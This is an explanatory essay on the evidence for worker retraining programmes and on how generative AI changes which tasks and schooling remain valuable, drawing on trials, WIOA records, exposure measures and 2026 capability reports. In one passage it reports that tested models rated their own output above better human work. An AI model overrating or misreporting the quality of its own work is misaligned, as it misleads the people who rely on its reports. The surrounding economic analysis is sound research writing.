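Large-scale federal retraining in the United States began with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which aimed to help people who had lost jobs to new technology. By the mid-1960s Congress had turned the programme mainly towards the poor, and the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 kept that emphasis until amendments from 1988 moved some money back to displaced workers. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) gave people vouchers for courses they chose themselves. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced it in 2014 and left the main programmes for adults largely unchanged. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate scheme from 1962, serves people who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

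### Why the effect is hard to measure

People often enrol in training just after their earnings have fallen, and many of them would have recovered without it. Suppose a machinist's earnings fall from $8,000 a quarter to $5,000 when the plant cuts shifts. The machinist takes a course and a year later earns $7,000 a quarter. In a before-and-after comparison, the course appears to have raised earnings by $2,000 a quarter. But if similar machinists who took no course also got back to $7,000, the course added nothing. Economists call the fall before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed it while evaluating federal training in the 1970s.

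People who enrol also differ from those who don't. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) describes 65,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15 per cent completed at least one community college course around that time. They were better educated than the others but had earned about the same, which was less than expected for their education. Their earnings may have been about to catch up even without the courses, or they may have been held back by something that employers could see and researchers could not.

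Assigning training places by lottery removes both problems. Without a lottery, researchers must compare trainees with similar people who did not train, or find an accident or official rule that gave training to some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### A year at community college

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used the Washington records to estimate how community college affected displaced workers' earnings, allowing for earlier differences in their pay. An academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. A year of technical, mathematical or scientific courses raised them by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women, while less technical courses added little or nothing. The average gains across all courses are close to the roughly 10 per cent that an extra year of ordinary schooling adds, which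 suggests that adults who return to education can gain about as much as young people.

Few displaced workers who enrolled in retraining stayed for a year, and most completed only a few classes. Experienced workers who lose a job can permanently lose a fifth or more of their pay. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a worker whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000. If retraining earns the same 7 per cent return as ordinary schooling, restoring the lost $5,000 requires an investment of about $71,000 ($5,000/0.07). That might consist of 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in forgone wages. Public programmes typically invest about a tenth as much. In a Texas trial, participants received an average of 20 weeks of help, at a cost of $1,300 to $3,000 each.

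Age matters too, because an older worker has less time to earn the investment back. Retraining pays for itself if

G × [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)] / r > C

where G is the yearly gain in pay, N the number of years left at work, r the interest rate and C the cost, including lost wages. With a gain of $2,000 a year, a cost of $10,000 and interest at 2 per cent, a 30-year-old with 35 working years left comes out $40,000 ahead. A 50-year-old with 15 years left comes out $15,700 ahead, and would need a gain of $3,900 a year to do as well as the 30-year-old.

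Enrolment in Washington State fits this calculation. Men aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to enrol than similar men aged 55 to 60. Among men who enrolled, age made little difference to the chance of finishing a class. But the older men who enrolled were probably those who expected to gain most, so those who stayed away might not have done as well. Telling people about courses may not persuade many more to enrol. When a federal experiment in 1996 mailed information about training to people with recent work experience, enrolment did not rise.

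### What the trials found

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on a randomised trial of services funded by the US Workforce Investment Act (WIA). The research firm Mathematica ran the trial in 28 randomly chosen local areas, with more than 35,000 jobseekers. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get that help and apply for training money. Over the next 30 months, access to one-to-one help raised earnings, but adding access to training money did not raise them further.

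People in the first two groups could still pay for courses in other ways, so the trial measured the effect of offering WIA money, which is smaller than the effect of training itself. The 30-month follow-up was also short, given that some of that time went on classes. Jobseekers entered the trial between November 2011 and April 2013, during the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and Fortson and colleagues accept that the results might have differed with a stronger economy or more funding. They think the findings probably still apply under WIOA. The trial does not show whether a long technical course helps a displaced worker, but it is strong evidence that the ordinary federal offer of training money had little effect.

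Other trials show a slightly better average result. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* (2026), by David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomised American studies. An offer of training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. By the formula above, with interest at 2 per cent, that gain takes about 15 years to repay the cost. A 50-year-old would break even at about 65, close to retirement, if the gain lasted that long.

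That average comes mostly from young, low-income jobseekers, according to the education newsletter Work Shift, and the courses took about six months. The review is therefore weaker evidence about a 50-year-old who has lost a skilled job. Results also vary a lot between programmes. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) collected 668 estimates from 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people into work, and only a third of the estimates were positive and statistically significant.

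### More time for displaced workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance is closer to the case of a worker whose job has gone for good. When a factory closes, its workers can get help only if a federal investigator decides that foreign trade was to blame. Some investigators approve far more cases than others, and which one gets a case is close to random. The economist Benjamin Hyman's 2018 paper *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* therefore compares workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with similar workers whose cases went to strict ones.

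Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. The gain in yearly earnings had shrunk to zero by the end of the decade, which suggests that the new skills lost value or that the other workers caught up.

Hyman's result is much better than the average for short courses, but training was only part of what these workers received. The programme also extends their unemployment benefits and helps with job search and moving costs, so they can afford to spend longer training or looking for work. It also includes wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. In 2024 Hyman and two co-authors found that this insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their total long-run earnings. Displaced workers may therefore need money and time as well as training.

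### Training tied to an industry

The largest gains in American trials come from sector programmes, which train people for particular jobs in an industry that is short of workers. According to a summary by J-PAL (2022), a research network that promotes randomised trials, Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg examined four randomised evaluations covering nine such programmes. Earnings rose by between a tenth and two-fifths, mainly because trainees got better-paid jobs. A small part of the gain came from more of them working.

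Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* lists the reasons Katz and others give for the success of sectoral training programmes. The programmes choose well-paid fields and teach skills that carry a certificate and are useful to more than one employer. They also help people get past barriers to hiring, which matters most for women and people of colour. Project QUEST and Year Up are two of the best-known programmes. A few programmes have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

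Most of these programmes screen applicants before admitting them. The lottery takes place after the screening, so it gives a fair estimate of the course's effect on people who passed, but not on those who were turned away. A trial of a few hundred people also cannot show whether a graduate got a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If an AI system put thousands of clerks in one city out of work, a programme that placed 200 of them with local hospitals might help its trainees but hardly change the number of unemployed people.

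Attempts to copy the successful programmes have often failed, as Anthropic's review acknowledges. It can take years to build relations with employers and learn which skills a region will need. The programmes also serve mainly disadvantaged workers, and the review cautions that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to regain their old incomes.

### From physical to mental work in Denmark

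The Danish study *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) comes closest to the popular idea that education moves displaced workers into harder mental work. It covers people who had worked steadily until an accident at work left them less able to do physical jobs. Such accidents are largely random, so the injured are less self-selected than people who sign up for a course.

The economists compared injured workers whose vocational training counted towards admission to a bachelor's programme with those whose training did not. They estimated that higher education moved injured workers off disability benefits and into full-time jobs in which they earned 25 per cent more than before the accident. They also calculated that subsidies for this kind of retraining pay for themselves. The degrees usually built on what the workers already knew. A carpenter with a back injury, for instance, might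 study construction management and take a job in the site office.

The study is good evidence that some adults from manual trades can learn demanding mental work. But only 13 per cent of injured workers enrolled in a degree at any level in the ten years after their accident, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The 25 per cent gain applies to people who were able to do a degree, and some others from the same trade might not have managed one.

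An injury also differs from displacement by a machine. The injured carpenter's trade still exists, so years of experience on building sites have some value in an office job. A translator displaced by software may find that demand for their experience has disappeared too, and that related office jobs are exposed to the same software.

### Two studies of the same American records

State agencies send the US Department of Labor a record of each person who uses WIOA services, usually with their earnings and sometimes with their occupation before and after. Two groups of researchers have used these records to study whether retraining protects people from automation, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

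In the revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) study 1.9 million spells of training from 2012 to 2024. People from occupations with high AI exposure gained about $900 a quarter from training before 2020, but $2,900 a quarter by 2022–24. The economists attribute most of this gain to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to the growth of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

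*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million records and found that programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) rarely moved people into work that is harder to automate. Among those with good enough data, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
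|---|---|---|
| People studied | Those who took occupational training | Nearly everyone who used WIOA services, about 5 per cent of whom had training |
| Compared with | Similar people who got only job-search help | Mainly the same people before they joined |
| A safer job is one with | Fewer tasks that AI could do | Fewer routine tasks |

The first row of the table explains much of the conflict. Most of the 23 million got help with finding a job, such as advice on a CV, and there is no reason to expect that to move a cashier into nursing. Jacobs and Canedy's figures look better for people who had formal training. Of these, 39 per cent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 per cent to work with fewer routine manual tasks, compared with about 22 per cent of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, though 39 per cent is nearly twice 22 per cent.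 Before training, the most common jobs in this group were customer service representative and cashier. Afterwards, 16 per cent were truck drivers and 10 per cent were registered or practical nurses.

The comparison groups matter because trainees start with low earnings. Trainees in 2023 had been earning roughly half as much before the programme as people who got no training, and they were younger, with a median age of 30 against 39. More than three-quarters of them earned more afterwards, but Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of this was recovery from an Ashenfelter dip, the temporary fall in earnings that often comes before training. Hyman and colleagues account for the dip by pairing each trainee with someone who got only job-search help. Both people in a pair left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group with similar AI exposure, and were as similar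 as possible in characteristics such as age, schooling and location. The two groups had similar earnings before training.

Matching cannot ensure that the people being compared are equally determined. The estimate of $2,900 a quarter comes to $11,600 a year, which is more than the best sector programmes achieved and over ten times the average in the 56 randomised studies. Some of that gap is expected, because the randomised figure averages over everyone offered a place, including people who never took it up, and because employers in 2022 were very short of staff. Even so, the true effect is probably a good deal smaller than $2,900 a quarter.

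The outcome measures differ just as much. Jacobs and Canedy score each person on an index:

I = 0.5W + 0.25C + 0.25M

W is the change in wages, and C and M are the reductions in routine mental and routine manual tasks, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A cashier who moves to a better-paid but equally routine job might have a W of 0.4 and score 0.2, which would count as a success even though the new job is no harder to automate. The median participant scored 0.01.

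A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver has clearly moved away from AI by Hyman and colleagues' measure. The move may count for little on Jacobs and Canedy's index of routine tasks, because a driver has fewer routine mental tasks but may well have more routine manual ones. If the same person became a paralegal instead, they could have less routine work but more exposure to AI. Jacobs and Canedy accept that their index cannot capture exposure to AI. They chose routine tasks because machines were taking those over between 2017 and 2023. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees in their study had lost their jobs for all kinds of reasons, not only because of AI. Neither study therefore tests retraining after mass displacement by AI.

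Missing data weaken both studies. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues could use only 108,215 of about 1.67 million training spells, mainly because most records lacked an occupation code. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the index by occupation for 22,972 people in a random tenth of their records, which implies about 230,000 of the 23 million. They also had to exclude anyone who did not find work, so their modest results are probably still too favourable. Hyman and colleagues also excluded people without steady earnings, but got nearly the same estimate when they included them.

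### How the August version differed

The August 2025 paper attracted attention for finding smaller gains among AI-exposed trainees who were aiming for another AI-exposed job. Using pooled data from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that AI-exposed trainees gained $1,470 a quarter, while those aiming for another AI-exposed job gained only about $1,040, 29 per cent less. In every group, the gains came mostly from the years when employers were shortest of staff. The economists suggested that a certificate helps more when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over.

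In the revised version, trainees from less exposed jobs did well throughout, and the sharp rise occurred among those from exposed jobs. A general staff shortage is therefore a less convincing explanation, since it should have helped both groups, but a shortage of truck drivers and nurses in particular would still fit the results. The explanation matters because gains that depend on employers being unusually eager to hire would disappear in a wave of layoffs, when people needed them.

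Both versions suggest that exposed workers did best by moving to jobs less exposed to AI. In the August paper, former customer service representatives typically found more physical jobs, such as driving trucks or moving furniture. These can be good jobs, and they sometimes pay better than the old ones. But they do not require more schooling or harder mental work, so these moves do little to support the claim that education leads to work that machines cannot do. Only people who became registered nurses, and a few others, followed something like the traditional path from more schooling to more demanding mental work.

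### Cost, gain and reach

WIOA's main programmes for adults issue about 200,000 training vouchers a year at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. In the average randomised trial, spending $13,000 on training raised earnings by $1,000 a year. At that rate, a $2,500 voucher would raise them by about $190 a year. Hyman and colleagues' estimate for the years before 2020 is much higher, at $3,600 a year. For the worker whose pay fell by $5,000, the voucher would replace about 4 per cent of the loss on the trial evidence and 72 per cent on Hyman and colleagues' estimate.

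The lower figure is probably too low, since trainees also spend months of their own time and often use other grants. But a return of $3,600 a year on $2,500 would make vouchers one of the best investments any government has found, and the WIA trial should have detected it easily. An average gain of a few hundred dollars a year is more believable, with much larger gains for people who complete a nursing course or get an apprenticeship. Jacobs and Canedy found the highest success rate among apprentices, who made up only 2 per cent of WIOA trainees in 2023–24. They also cite David Deming's estimate that about 40 per cent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant.

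About one in twenty people in the WIOA records received any training. Even if each of them gained the full $3,600 a year, the average gain across everyone who came for help would be $180. The records cover roughly 3.4 million completed periods of participation a year. Offering a course for each one, at the $13,000 typical of the trials, would cost about $44 billion, nearly ninety times current spending on vouchers.

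## Which tasks generative AI reaches that earlier machines could not

Schooling and retraining can protect people only if there is work left that machines cannot do. For about twenty years, economists had a good rule for identifying that work. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set it out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), where they argued that conventional software could take over routine tasks but not others.

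### Routine and non-routine tasks

The three economists sorted tasks in two ways, by whether they were mental or manual and by whether they were routine.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, simple bank-teller work | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, selling, managing people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning, truck driving |

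They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, help them in non-routine mental tasks, and make little difference to non-routine manual ones. A task counted as routine if someone could write down rules for doing it, whether or not people found it easy. Reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque was non-routine because nobody could write down such rules, even though most adults can do it.

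The scheme fitted the American evidence well. Changes in the mix of tasks could explain about 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, for example when a secretary stopped retyping letters and started organizing projects.

Programmers could not write rules for many tasks because much of the skill involved is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell", giving the example that we can recognize a face without being able to say how. Suppose a programmer wants software to flag rude emails. A list of insults misses "Thank you for finally replying", but a rule against "finally" also flags "I have finally finished the report". Each new rule creates new mistakes, although any office worker could sort the emails correctly.

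### Learning from examples

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples instead of rules. The program contains a very large number of adjustable values, which together determine its answer to any input. During training, a procedure measures how wrong each answer is and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are ordinary text and the task is to predict the next word. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of p, its error is

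error = −ln p

A probability of 0.05 gives an error of 3.0, while 0.5 gives 0.7. Over a vast amount of text, the values that predict best capture a great deal about how people write and reason. For instance, distinguishing rude emails from polite ones helps predict the replies, and no programmer has to define rudeness.

Developers then train the model further, using people's ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Training on checkable tasks does not depend on copying people, so human performance does not limit it.

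A machine therefore no longer needs explicit rules to do a task, but it does need plenty of examples or a reliable way to grade the result. Lawyers have left a huge written record of examples, but much of what a good manager knows about a team was never written down, and it may take years to see whether a decision was right. Whether a task meets either condition has no obvious connection with how much schooling it requires. Examples or tests are plentiful for three of the non-routine mental tasks in the table: diagnosis, legal writing and testing hypotheses.

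### How researchers score an occupation

Most measures of AI exposure start with O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in about 800 American occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic combined these scores with records of how people use its AI model, Claude. The resulting measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. It gives the task full weight if they hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude.

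A travel agent's job is one example. The tasks and schooling figures below come from the January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The other numbers are invented, and a real travel agent has more than four tasks.

| Task | Years of schooling | Share of time | Eloundou score | Use of Claude | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
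| Plan and sell tours | 13.5 | 40% | 1 | Shared | 70% |
| Work out costs | 13.4 | 20% | 0.5 | Handed over | 85% |
| Request tickets | 12.0 | 20% | 0.5 | None | – |
| Collect payment | 11.5 | 20% | 0 | None | – |

Exposure is each task's share of time multiplied by its score, summed across all tasks. On the Eloundou scores, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. Observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 40 per cent. The January report adds a third measure, which multiplies time by the AI's success rate and gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 45 per cent. If AI took over planning and costing completely, the average schooling needed for the agent's remaining tasks would fall from 12.8 years to about 11.8.

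Weighting tasks by the time they take can greatly change how exposed an occupation appears to be. People use Claude for only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one of them, typing in data from documents, takes up most of the day. As a result, data entry has an observed exposure of 67 per cent. Radiologists also rank higher with this weighting, because reading scans and writing reports fill much of their day. Microbiologists rank lower, because AI can't do their laboratory work.

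Claude rated the success of its own conversations, and users chose which tasks to try, probably avoiding those they expected to fail. The success rates are therefore at best a rough guide to how AI would perform across all the tasks in a job.

### Exposure and education

Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with the preparation an occupation requires, up to jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree, and then levels off. Actual use follows a similar pattern. In Anthropic's data, 17.4 per cent of the most exposed quarter of American workers have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of those with no observed exposure. The unexposed group, which includes cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, makes up 30 per cent of workers, and the most exposed group earned 47 per cent more on average. There are exceptions, such as customer service representatives. Few of them need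 a degree, but they rank second in observed exposure, after computer programmers (75 per cent).

The Economic Index includes separate estimates of the schooling a task requires and the schooling someone would need to understand what a user typed. People often confuse the two.

| Measure | Average years of schooling |
|---|---|
| All tasks in the American economy | 13.2 |
| Tasks for which people use Claude | 14.4 |
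| Users' requests, November 2025 | 12.2 |
| Users' requests, February 2026 | 11.9 |

Fan says that a typical AI-assisted task requires about twelve years of schooling and equates this with "post-secondary education". Twelve years is the end of high school in the United States, and the figure describes the wording of requests, many of which have nothing to do with work. The correct figure for tasks is 14.4 years, roughly a two-year college degree, which supports Fan's point better than the essay's figure. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that newer users were asking more casual questions, such as about sports results, and that some coding had moved to other products, so the fall from 12.2 to 11.9 years does not mean that AI became less useful for educated work. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) has no new figure for tasks, but it shows that requests range from under 10 years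 of schooling for recipes to more than 16 for academic papers.

The figure of 14.4 is uncertain too. O*NET does not record how much schooling each task needs, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from each task's wording, using the education of people in occupations with similar tasks. A legal secretary's search for relevant court decisions scores 17.7 years because it resembles what lawyers do. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker scores low, though it takes an electrician's expertise. The measure may therefore exaggerate how far AI is concentrated in skilled work.

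Removing the tasks that people already give to Claude would, on average, leave work that needs less schooling. Technical writers, for example, would no longer decide when a manual needs revision (18.7 years of schooling) but would still draw sketches (13.6 years). In some occupations, the remaining work would need more schooling. Property managers would lose record-keeping but still negotiate with lenders and architects. Computers changed many office jobs in this way after 1980, but this is no longer typical.

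### What AI could do by late 2026

Exposure scores describe tasks one at a time. Whole projects are a harder test for an AI agent, a program that works through many steps by itself, because it can fail at any step. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was published. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

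Research at AI companies is another test, since highly educated people do this work and the companies have a strong reason to automate it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents working alone completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring the training of models, but at only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run finished models for users.

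*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a person still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers also delegated very little high-level planning to the agents.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported less favourable results from testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better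 work by people.

These results can be reconciled, because a freelance project usually comes with a brief describing what the client wants, whereas Epoch AI's staff must often decide what is worth saying. Far more people are paid to follow a brief than to write one, so the freelance result still matters more for the labour market.

### Fan's ladder

Fan argues that schools can't keep responding to such advances as they have in the past. Fan bases this on Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six kinds of thinking that teachers use to set goals for pupils: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. In Fan's account, each new technology took over thinking near the start of the list, and schools shifted their teaching towards the end.

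| Technology | What it took over | What schools moved to |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and printing | Memorizing | Interpretation and critical reading |
| Calculators | Arithmetic | Concepts and problem-solving |
| Search engines and Wikipedia | Finding facts | Judging and combining sources |
| Generative AI | Analysis, evaluation and creation as well | ? |

Each move met resistance. Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and some schools banned calculators before American mathematics teachers accepted them in their 1989 standards. Fan argues that the moves worked because every earlier tool had a clear limit. Someone still has to choose which sum to enter into a calculator and weigh up the pages a search engine finds. A student can now ask a language model where five papers disagree, or what the best objection to a thesis is. Fan concludes that there is no higher level of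 thinking left to move to.

As evidence, Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude. Creating accounted for 39.8 per cent of them, analysing for 30.2 per cent and remembering for only 1.8 per cent. These figures measure what students delegate to Claude, not how well it does those tasks. Students rarely ask it to recall facts, perhaps only because search engines already do that.

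Fan later says this conclusion may be "too pessimistic" and suggests that the ladder needs more rungs. Besides judgement under uncertainty, Fan proposes "epistemic identity", meaning the questions a person thinks worth asking, the evidence they trust and the claims they are prepared to defend. In Fan's example, AI can give a doctoral student in the history of medicine several plausible readings of the sources, each with its best evidence, and the student needs a reason for preferring one.

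This revised argument is more careful, but it leaves open who would pay for such abilities. An economy may need only a few people to choose between interpretations of medical history. The cognitive ceiling would rise only if schools could teach these abilities to ordinary students and employers wanted many people who had them.

### Earlier machines also took skilled work

Machines did not always start with the simplest work. Early factories displaced skilled artisans, whom Fan mentions but leaves out of the ladder. The ladder's examples come mostly from classrooms. Calculators changed mathematics lessons, but Fan does not show that they put many people out of work, or that the new lessons led those people's children to other jobs.

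The American high school movement also departed from the ladder, since it taught large numbers of people mostly to remember, understand and apply, the three lowest levels of Bloom's list. Employers wanted a great deal of this expertise, and machines could not yet supply it. Displaced workers' prospects therefore depend on whether there is enough work, at any level of the list, that people can learn and machines cannot do.

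That makes the loss of the highest-skilled jobs less decisive than Fan suggests, but not very reassuring, because after machines took over artisans' work, the jobs that replaced it were simpler and worse paid for a long time.

### A teaching scheme is not a scale of difficulty for machines

Bloom's list puts creating last because a pupil usually needs knowledge and understanding first, but machines do not have to learn in that order. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that making a computer play draughts well was easier than giving it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. A language model can write a passable sonnet, which counts as creating, and still get a simple fact wrong.

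Generative AI's success seems to depend more on a task's length than on the education it requires. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, Claude succeeded at 70 per cent of tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66 per cent of college-level ones. When businesses ran Claude through their own software, its success rate fell from about 60 per cent on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45 per cent on those that would take five hours or more. In ordinary chat, where users could correct mistakes as they went, its success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Models have improved considerably since then, but OpenAI's figures show that length was still an obstacle in autumn 2026, though it was shrinking.

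Fan cannot infer from AI's ability to analyse and create that no work is left for people at those levels of Bloom's taxonomy, because "creating" covers both a birthday poem and a new theory of inflation. This objection also undermines the usual advice that schools should teach more analysis and creativity. If tasks higher in the taxonomy are not always harder for machines, such teaching will not necessarily lead pupils to work that machines can't do.

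### Exposure is not displacement

People often do not use AI for tasks that it could in theory speed up. Eloundou and colleagues gave authorizing drug refills the highest score, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. People may still do a task themselves because of legal limits, unsuitable software or the need for checking. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but observed use covered 33 per cent.

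Earlier forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution. A prominent study judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to relocation abroad, but ten years later employment in most of them had grown healthily. Official American projections also imply only a modest effect from AI. An occupation with 10 percentage points more observed exposure has projected growth 0.6 points lower between 2024 and 2034. This implies growth about 4.5 points lower for computer programmers than for an occupation with no exposure. In the past, the official projections have been little more accurate than extending existing trends.

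The distinction between exposure and displacement remains valid however capable AI becomes, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2023. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a model could double a worker's speed, which assumes that a worker still does the task. A client who can get an acceptable result from an agent may not need a freelancer. The gap between what AI could do and what firms use it for also protects workers only until firms have changed their software, contracts and habits.

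### Judgement and responsibility

Experienced workers tend to think that people will still be needed for judgement. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

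They may be right, or they may overestimate how special their own work is. Beginners also usually get simpler tasks. Over a third of all respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

So far, practice at AI companies favours experienced workers. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. By August 2026, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so many were building tools to monitor the agents instead.

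Two companies that sell AI are not typical employers, but they have handed over more work to it than most, and their people were left largely with choosing and checking. Epoch AI found the models weak at exactly these tasks, which explains why people still did them. This is the best remaining reply to Fan's claim that there is no higher level, but it is also the one most at risk from further progress, because people already leave more decisions to AI when the software makes it easy. In Anthropic's data, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical session that produced one in Claude Code, where the AI works more independently, contained a single instruction.

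People may keep some work because someone has to be responsible for it, whatever AI can do. A court may insist on a human lawyer, and a hospital may want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis, even if software makes fewer mistakes. Rules like these can protect work for as long as people want them, but they do not set how many people the work requires. If one radiologist can check and sign the reports that five used to write, a rule requiring a radiologist's signature protects only one of the five jobs.

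### Physical and personal work

Language models cannot lift a patient or mend a boiler, but physical work is not necessarily safe from automation. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings such as a well-organized warehouse. Together, robots and language models could do or help with tasks that take up about 80 per cent of working time. The rest is highly personal work or needs physical skills that robots lack.

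Cost limits the use of robots much more than ability does. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Their abilities are also improving slowly. Each year robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they could not do before, and at that rate it would take about 34 years to halve what is left. Both forecasts depend on past trends continuing, which they may not if AI speeds up robotics research.

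Truck driving and nursing are the two most common jobs for people who had formal training under the American retraining programme. Driving is highly exposed to robots that already exist, while nursing is not, because robots can do little of the work even under controlled conditions. General repair work is similarly hard to automate. Nursing fits the traditional argument for more schooling well, because it takes years of study and leads to demanding work that machines cannot do. Repair work fits the argument only in part, because a good repairer needs a great deal of skill but learns most of it on the job or in an apprenticeship rather than in school.

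## What happens to the value of education when AI can do educated work

AI could affect graduates' work in at least four ways. It could replace graduates, make them more productive, let people without degrees do their jobs, or create new work that needs a degree. All four can happen at once in different jobs, so the value of education depends on which effects are strongest.

### Four effects on the same job

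Suppose a town's firms buy 1,000 market reports a week. (These numbers are invented.) A graduate analyst earns $1,200 a week and writes 10 reports, so each report costs $120 and the town employs 100 analysts. People without degrees earn $800 a week in other jobs, so the degree raises pay by half. They could write only 4 reports a week, at $200 each, so nobody hires them as analysts.

Suppose an AI system starts replacing analysts by writing acceptable reports on its own for $50 each. An analyst who writes 10 a week can then earn at most $500, which is less than people without degrees earn elsewhere. Analysts leave the occupation, and their degrees keep their value only if they lead to some other job.

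Suppose AI doubles an analyst's output to 20 reports a week and halves the price of a report to $60. If firms then buy 3,000 reports a week, the town needs 150 analysts, and their pay tends to rise. If firms buy only 1,500, it needs 75. Some analysts will lose their jobs unless demand at least doubles when the price halves.

In this example, AI makes the work easier, raising a graduate's weekly output from 10 reports to 20 and that of someone without a degree from 4 to 16. The worker without a degree earns $800 a week, so can now supply reports for $50 each. To compete at that price, the graduate has to accept $1,000 a week for 20 reports. The graduate is twice as productive as before, but the pay advantage over the worker without a degree has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent.

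*New work.* AI cuts the number of analysts from 100 to 75, but firms want 30 people to check automated reports for errors. At first only graduates can do this, so the town employs 105 graduates instead of 100. If people without degrees later learn to do the checking, the graduates' advantage fades.

In the two-group wage equation, the relative demand for graduates falls when AI replaces them, rises when AI creates new work for them, and can rise or fall when AI increases productivity. When AI makes graduate work easy enough for people without degrees to do, the effect is more like a sudden increase in the supply of graduates, without anyone spending longer in school.

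### The same task with and without AI

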